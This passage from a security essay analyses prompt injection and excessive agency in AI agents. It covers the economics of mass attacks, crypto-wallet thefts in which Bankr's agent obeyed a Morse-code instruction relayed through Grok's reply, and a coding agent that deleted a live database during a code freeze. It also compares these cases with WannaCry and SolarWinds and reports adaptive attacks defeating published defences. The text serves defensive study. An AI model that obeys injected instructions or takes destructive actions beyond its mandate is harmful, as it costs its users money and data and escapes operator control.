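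A low limit does much less to deter someone who attacks everyone at once. The injection sent to a million assistants in the earlier example cost $3,000 and worked on 200 of them, so the attacker would break even at an average of $15 per victim. A company with a $5,000 limit may be safe from an attacker who would have to study it first, but it would still be well worth including in a mass attack.

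The calculation also depends on whether the attacker can keep the money. Unlike most bank transfers, a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final once the network has recorded it. This probably helps explain why the best-known thefts from AI agents involve cryptocurrency.

### Thefts from agents that hold money

The Bankr service lets people trade cryptocurrency by giving an AI agent instructions in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok has an X account and replies to people who mention it, so it had a wallet too. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered this wallet.

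CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X, although the attacker's own message had disappeared. The wallet held a membership token that apparently widened what it could transfer. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok, which translated it into English in a public reply. The translation contained an instruction for Bankr's agent to send tokens to the attacker, and the agent carried it out. Grok had only decoded a message, which is harmless for a chatbot, but Bankr's agent treated the reply as permission to spend.

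CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the membership token in the wallet, whereas BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it as a gift. If BeInCrypto is right, the attacker increased the system's authority before attacking it, and an owner who had checked the wallet's permissions a week earlier would have been falsely reassured.

Bankr's agent sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* values them at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer and identifies the transaction in the network's public record. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, gives the same number of tokens and two slightly different ranges for their value. The number of tokens is well established, but their dollar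 value depends on which price is used. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds were returned, which would leave about $35,000 missing if the total was $174,000.

To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok. The developer said that a rewritten version lacked this protection, and Bankr has since added a stronger block.

The cause of a second breach is less clear. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that on 19 May Bankr found that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign of a login to his Bankr account and suspected that the attacker had obtained his wallet's private keys in some other way. If so, the agent's authority was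 irrelevant. Xian identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere, and the total loss is unconfirmed.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether in March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) puts the loss at roughly $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts it at about $106,200 (55.5 ether). The agent's maintainer blamed a break-in to its control dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The database entry describes both a break-in and false instructions. The attacker reportedly used the dashboard to queue two prompts that told the agent to send the money. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its operator's instructions from a stranger's might have obeyed, because the prompts came through the operator's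 controls. A spending limit enforced outside the model could have reduced the loss.

These thefts show that criminals will steal from an agent that can move money, but not that agents are more attractive targets than other places where people keep cryptocurrency. Bitcoinist also mentions an April 2026 breach of the cryptocurrency service Kelp that cost $292 million, more than 1,600 times the value of the tokens that left Grok's wallet.

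### Excessive agency and least agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers the risk of giving an AI system more power than it should have. It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, regardless of whether the model followed an injection, made a mistake or went wrong for some other reason.

The entry gives three causes. With excessive functionality, the system has tools it doesn't need, such as a document reader that can also delete files. With excessive permissions, a tool has too much access to other systems. For example, it might fetch a single user's documents through an account that can open everyone's. With excessive autonomy, the system takes important actions without anyone checking them.

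OWASP illustrates all three with an email assistant much like Maya's. The assistant only needs to summarise incoming mail, but the add-on its developer chose can also send messages. The developer could use an add-on that only reads mail, connect to the mailbox with read-only permission, or let the assistant write drafts but have the user press "send". Any one of these would prevent the assistant from forwarding the mail by itself.

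OWASP introduced the design principle of least agency with its list of risks for agents. Aikido, a security company, summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, another security company, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where an agent adds no value. For example, an ordinary program may check invoices against purchase orders just as well as an agent, and an attacker can't use prompt injection to make it pay a different invoice.

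But "excessive" is relative to the task. If a company regularly receives invoices for $50,000 and wants its assistant to pay them on its own, a $50,000 limit might be necessary, but the assistant would still be worth $50,000 to an attacker. Least agency removes authority that serves no purpose, and the company has to decide separately whether the remaining authority is worth the risk.

### How much authority companies grant

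TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that agents run critical workflows and execute code, often without human oversight, and that many inherit credentials from people or existing systems. An agent with an employee's login can do nearly everything the employee can, even if its job is only to prepare a weekly report. The system's records may also not show whether the employee or the agent took an action.

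The available figures mostly measure what went wrong. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey for SailPoint, which sells software for managing access to computer systems. In it, 80% of companies said their AI agents had taken unintended actions, 39% that agents had accessed systems they weren't authorised to use, and 23% that someone had tricked agents into revealing credentials. These answers suggest that many agents can reach more than their owners intended. They don't show how many accounts a typical agent can open or what it may do without approval, and a company could answer yes after one minor mistake in a year.

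CryptoSlate mentions an estimate that $28 trillion flows through crypto's "agent economy", but this is a poor measure of how much money companies let language models spend. Bots moving stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady price, account for 76% of the total, and a program can do that by following fixed rules. Comparable figures for hiring and government are hard to find. Some people put injections in job listings and CVs because they expect a model to read them, but this doesn't show how often that model makes the decision.

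### Whether attackers respond to authority

Google argued in April 2026 that AI systems had become much more capable, "increasing their value as targets". It noted that attackers used to have little to gain from compromising these systems, which carried out their instructions unreliably. Attackers have also begun using agents to lower their own costs. Google therefore expected attempts at indirect prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated.

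This argument about capability also applies to authority. Permission to make a bank transfer is worth little to an attacker if the agent usually gets stuck halfway through the form. As agents become more reliable, the same permissions become more valuable, even if their owners grant no new ones. Google's evidence is weaker than its reasoning, because its scan didn't record what any of the targeted systems could do.

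OWASP's rankings offer only weak support for the claim, because OWASP's definition of excessive agency includes accidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this risk rose from sixth to third in the August 2026 list. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity said that expert judgment and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on this risk. But some failures caused by excessive agency involve no attacker. Cycode describes a coding agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze without any attacker's involvement. Many such incidents would be evidence that authority makes failures worse, but not of how attackers choose their targets.

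One reason for doubt is that attackers often can't see a system's authority from outside. Suppose one invoice assistant in ten has a $50,000 limit, the rest have a $5,000 limit, and attackers can't tell them apart. The average limit is $9,500, so an attack with a 20% chance of success would gain $1,900 on average, less than the $5,000 it costs. If a $200 probe can reveal the limit, an attacker would spend an average of $2,000 to find an assistant with the higher limit. Attacking that assistant would gain $10,000 on average, leaving an expected profit of $3,000 after the cost of the probes and the attack.

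Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, says attackers increasingly map a system's tools and restrictions before they exploit it. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a product that detects this kind of probing, so the claim needs independent support. Attackers can see what authority some systems have without much probing. Many exposed Ollama servers publicly list tool use among their models' capabilities, and anyone can look up the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet if they know its address.

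Secrecy can also hurt owners who have been careful. If half of the invoice assistants had the $50,000 limit, the average limit would be $27,500 and the expected gain from an attempt would be $5,500. Attacking any of them would then be worthwhile, including those with a $5,000 limit. A company that limits its assistant's authority might therefore want attackers to know the limit.

Powerful systems may also have better protection, which would make authority a poor guide to which systems get attacked. This would cancel out the attraction only if an attack's chance of success fell as fast as the system's authority rose. If each attempt costs $5,000, an assistant with a $500,000 limit is worth attacking unless the chance of success is below 1%. Some companies may manage this, especially banks, which have long experience of protecting payments. Bankr's agent, by contrast, could still move money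 after it lost the block on Grok's replies.

Finally, attacks may be rising simply because there are more AI systems. That could explain the 32% rise in malicious injections that Google measured over three months. If the number of agents reading the web had doubled in that time, injections per agent would have fallen by about a third. To find out whether authority attracts attacks, someone would have to compare attack rates for systems that differ in authority but are otherwise alike.

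### A honeypot test that varies authority

The closest existing experiment was on AI routers, which do the same job as AI gateways but are often run by strangers, who can read and alter everything that passes through. Frances reports in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* that researchers at the University of California tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the instructions for an agent's tools, 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet.

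Some routers waited for 50 or more requests before doing anything malicious, so a short test would have missed them. The researchers also warned that a router could exploit agents in "YOLO mode", which carry out tool requests without asking anyone. The experiment shows that some operators will take credentials and money when they get the chance. But the researchers didn't compare bait with different amounts of authority, so the experiment can't show whether more authority would have attracted more thieves.

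A honeypot study could make that comparison. Researchers would set up a few hundred decoy agents with the same model, software and weaknesses, and randomly assign each one a description of its tools. Half would advertise that they can pay up to $500 without approval, and the other half up to $50,000. No real money would be involved. Both groups would need the same mix of cloud providers and regions, because attackers may scan some networks more than others.

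Both groups of decoys should receive the first greeting equally often, since a scanner sends it before reading the description. If authority attracts attackers, more of them should then return to the high-limit decoys, spend longer there or write instructions fitted to the payment tool. Adding decoys that advertise a $50,000 limit but require a person's approval would test whether attackers care about autonomy as well as money.

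The researchers would have to count attackers instead of sessions. Suppose 10% of attackers return to the low-limit decoys and 15% to the high-limit ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 680 independent attackers in each group. Zenity Labs saw about 1,000 addresses request model lists in just over three months, and some of those probably belonged to the same people. The study would therefore need more decoys or more time.

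Experienced attackers might also suspect a trap if an unprotected server offered to pay strangers $50,000. Researchers could reduce this problem by planting stolen-looking credentials, as in the router experiment, with some labelled read-only and others labelled administrator. They could then record which ones attackers tried first.

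## What broad attacks on hospitals, companies and governments suggest

Hospitals, ministries and large companies had authority over people's lives and money long before AI agents did, and attackers have broken into many of them. The table compares five large campaigns. Many of the victims were harmed only because they used widely used software.

| Campaign | Way in | How it spread | Choice of victims | Who suffered | Fix when it began |
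|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Flaw in Windows file sharing | By itself, between computers | None | Hospitals and others in at least 100 countries | Available for 59 days |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian tax software | By itself, mostly with stolen passwords | Ukrainian institutions, but it went further | Ukrainian and foreign organisations | Covered only part of the attack |
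| SolarWinds, 2020 | Malicious software update | Customers installed it | Fewer than 100 of nearly 18,000 exposed customers | US agencies and companies | None |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Unknown flaw in a file-transfer program | Attackers broke into each server | Users of the program | Organisations whose files it held | None |
| SharePoint, July 2025 | Flaws in a document-sharing server | Attackers broke into each server | Probably varied between attackers | Public bodies and companies | Incomplete |

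### Hospitals that nobody had aimed at

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. On 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers around the world. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the National Health Service (NHS) was not the specific target. The malware exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, so it could spread through a hospital without anyone opening an email.

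In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Staff at 34 trusts lost access to infected devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some shut down their systems as a precaution and others relied on an infected trust for records or test results. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500, using the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, so the attackers gained nothing from this disruption.

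Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 and could have received the patch. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated. Some of these were MRI scanners whose suppliers controlled the software, so hospitals couldn't have updated them. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them act.

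In the WannaCry attack, a hospital's size and when the malware reached it seem to have mattered more than its value to an attacker. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions. NHS England believes WannaCry reached those regions early in the day, before a researcher found a way to switch it off that evening. Two-thirds of the infected trusts had more staff than the median trust, perhaps because the malware could spread further in a large Windows network. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership.

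### An attack on Ukraine that spread abroad

NotPetya struck about six weeks later. The UK Foreign Office blamed the Russian military and said the primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) traces the attack to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program whose development systems the attackers had entered by 14 April. Compromising its supplier let them reach much of Ukraine's economy without picking victims one by one, but they had no way to keep the malware inside the country once it had entered an international company's network.

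NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but CISA found that it usually spread more effectively by stealing Windows passwords and using them with ordinary administration tools to get into other computers. The March patch did not stop this, so the malware could still spread from one infected computer to a fully patched one.

The antivirus company ESET estimated that 80% of NotPetya infections were in Ukraine, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents*. The financial losses were less concentrated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) describes an indictment alleging nearly $1 billion in losses for three victims: a large US drug manufacturer, the delivery company TNT Express, and Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley lost critical systems, including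 those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. These remain allegations, since no court has tried the officers. *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, gives an estimate of more than $10 billion for worldwide losses. If both figures are about right, these three organisations outside Ukraine bore up to a tenth of the total.

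The malware's ransom demand was most likely a cover. It had brought in only about $10,000 by 4 July, and the ID given to each victim had no apparent link to the key for recovering the files, so paying would probably not have helped. Most attackers described so far wanted money, data or computing power and gain little by harming people who have none of these, but an attacker who wants disruption has much less reason to avoid bystanders.

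### Wide access and a short list of victims

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that organisations use to manage their networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into the company's systems as early as January 2019. From February 2020, the intelligence service added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then included in several Orion updates. Customers could download these updates from late March to early June.

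Once installed, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks to avoid detection. It then collected information about the customer's systems and sent it to the attackers, who decided whether to go further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. The customers they pursued were valuable for intelligence and included several US government agencies.

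The smaller number is uncertain. In February 2021, a White House official counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to HSToday. That is slightly more than SolarWinds' estimate, possibly because the attackers also used other ways in. Both figures include only the break-ins that investigators found, and GAO warned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access to some networks.

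It isn't clear whether SolarWinds was a targeted attack. The attackers may have chosen Orion because particular agencies used it, and compromised its other customers incidentally. Or they may have wanted a large pool of victims to look through later. The malicious updates would have been the same in either case. The other 17,900 or so customers were at more risk than the outcome suggests, because the attackers could have used the same access for something far more destructive.

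The criminal group CL0P sorted through its victims only after stealing their data. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) describes its attack in early 2023 on GoAnywhere, a program for transferring files between organisations. The group claimed about 130 victims in ten days. Over the following weeks it went through the stolen files and sent ransom notes to senior executives, whose details it had probably found in public sources. There was no sign that CL0P had moved from the GoAnywhere servers into the rest of its victims' networks. It didn't need to, because the servers already held files that their owners might pay to keep private.

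### Attacks that began before a fix

On 27 May 2023, CL0P began exploiting MOVEit Transfer through an SQL injection flaw unknown to its maker, Progress Software. The attackers installed a small program on each server to run commands and copy files from its database. Progress then published a fix, and on 2 June CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. Even a customer who patched within an hour of the fix's release could have had everything on the server stolen several days earlier.

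The FBI and CISA published their advisory eleven days after the attacks began, too early for a reliable count of victims. It gives an estimate that the people behind CL0P had compromised more than 8,000 organisations worldwide, but that figure covers years of phishing and other attacks as well as MOVEit.

The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 showed that a fix can also be incomplete. Organisations use SharePoint to store and share documents. The attackers exploited flaws in servers that customers ran themselves, not in Microsoft's cloud version. Microsoft released updates on 8 July, but attackers found a way around them, and Microsoft released stronger ones about two weeks later. It linked the attacks to two Chinese state groups and to a third group in China that installed ransomware, so the same flaws were used for both spying and extortion. The US Department of Energy confirmed that the attackers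 had reached a small number of its systems.

Some of the SharePoint attackers stole cryptographic keys that would let them back in even after the owner patched the server. In 2021, attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. According to GAO, about 400,000 customers were at risk, and the programs attackers left behind to keep their access still worked after the patch. With MOVEit, an attacker's account could survive in the database even if the victim rebuilt the web server.

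Installing patches promptly would have completely stopped only one of the five campaigns, WannaCry, which made the practice well known. In the SolarWinds campaign, the customers who installed updates promptly were the ones who received the malicious code.

### How intrusions usually begin

Most breaches never become famous, so the five campaigns are a poor guide to how attackers normally get in. A yearly study of breaches by the telecoms company Verizon provides better evidence. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw (Verizon, 2026), up from 20% the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Stolen or misused credentials, previously the most common way in, accounted for 13% (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*), so more than half of breaches began in some other way.

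The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The records come from Verizon itself, incident responders, law enforcement and industry. A breach can be included only if someone noticed it and a contributor recorded it, so the records are not a random sample. The number of breaches nearly doubled from 12,195 the year before. Part of the rise from 20% to 31% could therefore reflect a change in which breaches reached Verizon rather than a change in how attackers work.

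These percentages cover only breaches that happened, so they don't give an organisation's chance of suffering one. They also don't show whether the attacker chose the victim. A spy who wants one ministry's documents and a gang that attacks every MOVEit server would both count as exploiting a flaw.

Slow patching probably matters more in ordinary breaches than in the famous ones. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers using AI. Surveyed organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under attack, according to the security company Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). But the data end in October 2025, before the latest AI models appeared, so the role of AI may have grown since.

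### Where AI systems resemble these institutions

The comparison is closest for the software around the model. Like a MOVEit server, an AI gateway such as LiteLLM can be open to the internet and hold material that belongs to many users. Attackers have exploited an SQL injection flaw in each, and this kind of attack works on both for the same reason. Continuing attacks on a LiteLLM flaw from 2024 suggest that operators of AI software can also be slow to patch.

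AI companies also depend on shared suppliers, as the malicious LiteLLM releases showed. An attacker who gets into a supplier can look through the victims before choosing which to pursue, as the SolarWinds attackers did. A company can't rely on being unimportant, because the attackers learn how important it is only after they have got in.

Planted text, like malware, can harm bystanders. A site owner who hides an instruction to spoil the work of companies that copy pages in bulk can't easily restrict it to those companies. It might also disrupt an assistant that is reading the page aloud to a blind customer. The attackers behind NotPetya also had an opponent in mind and used a method that affected other people, though with far more serious results.

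The 46 NHS trusts that had reported no infection were still disrupted. Similarly, if a serious attack on a popular AI agent forced its maker to switch the agent off, every customer would lose it, including those the attacker never reached. A hospital that relied on the agent to book appointments might then have to cancel some of them.

### Where the comparison is weaker

WannaCry's exploit was reliable enough for the worm to spread through large networks within hours. Injected text works only some of the time, which makes it harder for an attack to spread. Suppose each infected computer can reach 50 others, of which five are unpatched, and the exploit always works on those five. Each infection then causes five more. If a hijacked assistant writes to 50 other assistants, and each follows the text 0.5% of the time, each infection causes 0.25 more on average and the attack soon dies out.

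This protection is weaker when the assistants share a model. In the late-2025 competition, texts that had already succeeded once against a Claude model succeeded against it again at least half the time. At a 50% success rate, each hijacked assistant in the example would hijack 25 others, five times as many as the computer worm. WannaCry is therefore a poor guide to how a text that usually fails would spread, but it may be a reasonable guide for a text that an attacker has already tested on the assistants' model.

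Patching also protects AI systems less completely than it could have protected the NHS in 2017. A Windows computer with the March 2017 update was safe from the flaw that WannaCry used, and NHS Digital could in principle have counted the computers that still needed it. A model maker can train a model to resist a particular injected text, but the attacker can reword it, and nobody can list all the wordings that would still work. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued that there may never be a complete fix. An operator might therefore do everything its supplier recommends and still be exposed to the next version of the attack.

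Companies that run AI models on their own servers are better placed to distribute the fixes that do exist. They can change a model for every customer in an evening, much as Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after WannaCry struck, 44% of GP practices had applied the necessary patches, according to the National Audit Office. It was a weekend, but even in a national emergency thousands of separate organisations couldn't all update at once. The SharePoint and Exchange attacks also affected servers that customers ran themselves, where each owner had to install the fix. People who run an open model on their own machines still have to install fixes themselves.

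A central update helps only after someone has noticed the attack. A security company did not find evidence of the SolarWinds campaign until November 2020, about eight months after the first malicious updates appeared. An attack that changes an AI system's recommendations might go unnoticed for longer, because customers would still receive plausible answers. Central updates also allow an attacker who controls a company's systems to send a malicious update to every customer at once.

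Updating the model may not undo the harm. The attackers who broke into Exchange servers left behind programs that remained after the servers were patched, and a false note in an agent's memory could similarly remain after a model update. The updated model might reject the email that planted the note but still rely on the note.

### Famous attacks are the ones that worked

People still write about these five campaigns because they all succeeded. If attackers launched 2,000 broad campaigns and only the five that did serious damage became famous, a list of famous campaigns would show a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 0.25%. The five cases prove that one flaw or supplier can harm many institutions, but they can't show how often this happens because the real number of attempts is unknown.

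Luck also affects which attacks become famous. WannaCry might have done much more damage if the researcher had found the kill switch three days later, after GP practices had reopened on Monday. The malicious code that reached users of Amazon Q in July 2025 failed only because the attacker made a syntax error. Without that error, it might have become the standard example of a broad attack on AI users, even though the attacker's access and intentions would have been the same.

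To measure the risk, researchers would need to follow a random sample of organisations, including those that suffer no breach, and record failed attacks as well as successful ones. For AI systems, they would also need to know how many agents each organisation runs and what the agents can do. Verizon's figures can't measure this risk because they come from organisations that have already had an incident.

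The lack of an AI disaster on this scale is weak evidence of safety. The five campaigns took place over about eight years, or roughly 0.6 a year. If such events occurred at random at that rate, a given two-year period would have a 30% chance of containing none. Agents with access to email, payments and company files have been in wide use for only a few years, so we might not have seen such a disaster yet even if the long-run risk were as high as it has been for ordinary software.

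## Which defences work against untargeted and targeted attackers

An operator can make a model less likely to follow injected text, limit what an attacker could do with a hijacked system, and block intruders from the software around the model. A filter that stops most untargeted attacks may only briefly delay someone who wants one company's files, because that person can keep trying. A low spending limit can deter an attacker who would have to study the company first, but not one who attacks everyone at once.

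### Training a model to resist

Model makers train models to ignore injections by showing them examples, but attackers can write new ones, so the makers need a steady supply of attacks that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the company's Atlas browser agent. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text several times before committing to it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage over them. In one attack it found, an email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that succeed, then repeats the process.

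Google does something similar with Gemini. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers it pays, and public reports. It generates variants of each attack, trains on some and keeps the rest for testing. Gavish says this has reduced the success rate of attacks, but neither his post nor OpenAI's gives a figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

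### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes more detail in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. The table shows results that VentureBeat took from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds on top of the model's training.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
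|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, against Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The safeguards prevented about 70% of the single attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, but they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 by only about 27%. The models and settings differ, so this is only weak evidence that safeguards help less against a persistent attacker. Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in the coding results, more likely because the attacker was stronger than because the model was weaker. This is a good reason not to compare figures from different system cards.

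The Decoder reports that no attack on the browser agent of Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 test scenarios. These were probably the same 129 web environments, kept out of training by Anthropic, in which VentureBeat says professional red-teamers (people paid to test a system by attacking it) had attacked Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did much worse there than in the coding test. The Opus 5 result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if they were a random sample of what an agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

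Other companies' models were more vulnerable than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's test. Within 15 attempts, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5. According to figures quoted by Schneier, the rate was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. GPT-5.5 was at 20.8% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, so a newer model isn't necessarily much safer. Choosing one model over another can reduce the risk about tenfold, which is more than many add-on products can offer.

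### Markers, detectors and attackers who adapt

Developers who can't retrain a model can try to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, marks the text so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Developers can also add a detector, usually a smaller model that flags suspected injections in each text.

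*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that most tests of such defences were too easy, because researchers usually tried a fixed list of old attacks, whereas a real attacker adapts to the defence. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, using automated attackers that learned from each failure and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

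| Defence against injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool requests | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

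With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for the two marking methods and 2% for MetaSecAlign. A company that relied on those figures would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

Injections that read like ordinary office procedure are especially hard for detectors to catch, because a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless mail. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

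Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers in these tests the advantage of plenty of computing power and, against detectors, a score showing how suspicious each text looked. The models behind the defences are now old, and the rates can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different tests. The paper found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the marking methods and those that worked without them. The researchers didn't dismiss detectors altogether, because they are easy to install and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Much of what people have found on the open web fits that description.

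Training can probably do better than these results suggest. The trained models in the study had learned from attacks prepared beforehand. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave real protection only when new attacks were generated against the model as it learned. OpenAI's method for Atlas is much closer to this.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Several papers have since made adaptive testing easier or tried it on newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite injections after a small number of attempts, so a researcher doesn't need the resources of a large laboratory. Across five models and six sets of tasks, fixed tests often made defences look much better than they were. In the most extreme case, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. That is far below the 71% in the earlier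 study, perhaps because the attacker made less effort.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed all of their secrets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds.

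The only defence that held was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked each answer before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because the software could be programmed with the exact secrets to look for. Such a filter couldn't detect a false bank account number in a summary of Maya's email, because nothing in the number itself shows that it is false.

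*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that its strongest attackers still compromised the most robust and capable models of late 2026. These attackers were groups of agents that shared notes on what had worked.

### Limits on what a hijacked agent can do

If an operator assumes the model will sometimes obey a stranger, the next step is to limit the damage. David C recommends "deterministic" safeguards, meaning rules in ordinary software that give the same result however persuasive the injected text is. He also repeats a principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails Maya has no right to search her company's contracts, so her assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it reads the stranger's email.

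OWASP's principle of least agency is that an agent should have no more authority than it needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a permission can be right for one task and wrong for another. In its example, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is approved and the price is within the agent's payment limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Limiting the agent's permissions to its assigned task would prevent this mistake and also stop an attacker who wanted the same result.

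The guide advises companies to put each limit as close as possible to the thing it protects. The payment system should enforce the spending limit, so that a hijacked agent can't get past it by persuasion. A code repository should let an agent propose a change but not merge it. A second model that reviews the agent's actions can help spot odd ones, but the text that hijacked the agent might also fool the reviewing model. The guide says such a check should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

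The most familiar limit is having a person confirm an agent's actions. Atlas, for example, requires confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. The request must be specific to be useful, and the guide recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it changes and where any data will go. But approval comes too late to prevent some harms. An agent that has already read confidential records may leak them by another route, even if the person refuses to let it send the email.

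People also tire of being asked for approval. Someone who approves forty harmless requests a day will probably approve the next one without reading it, so approval is most useful when the agent rarely asks for it. OpenAI also recommends running Atlas logged out of websites unless the task needs an account, a measure that requires no vigilance.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for stealing data into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

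- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

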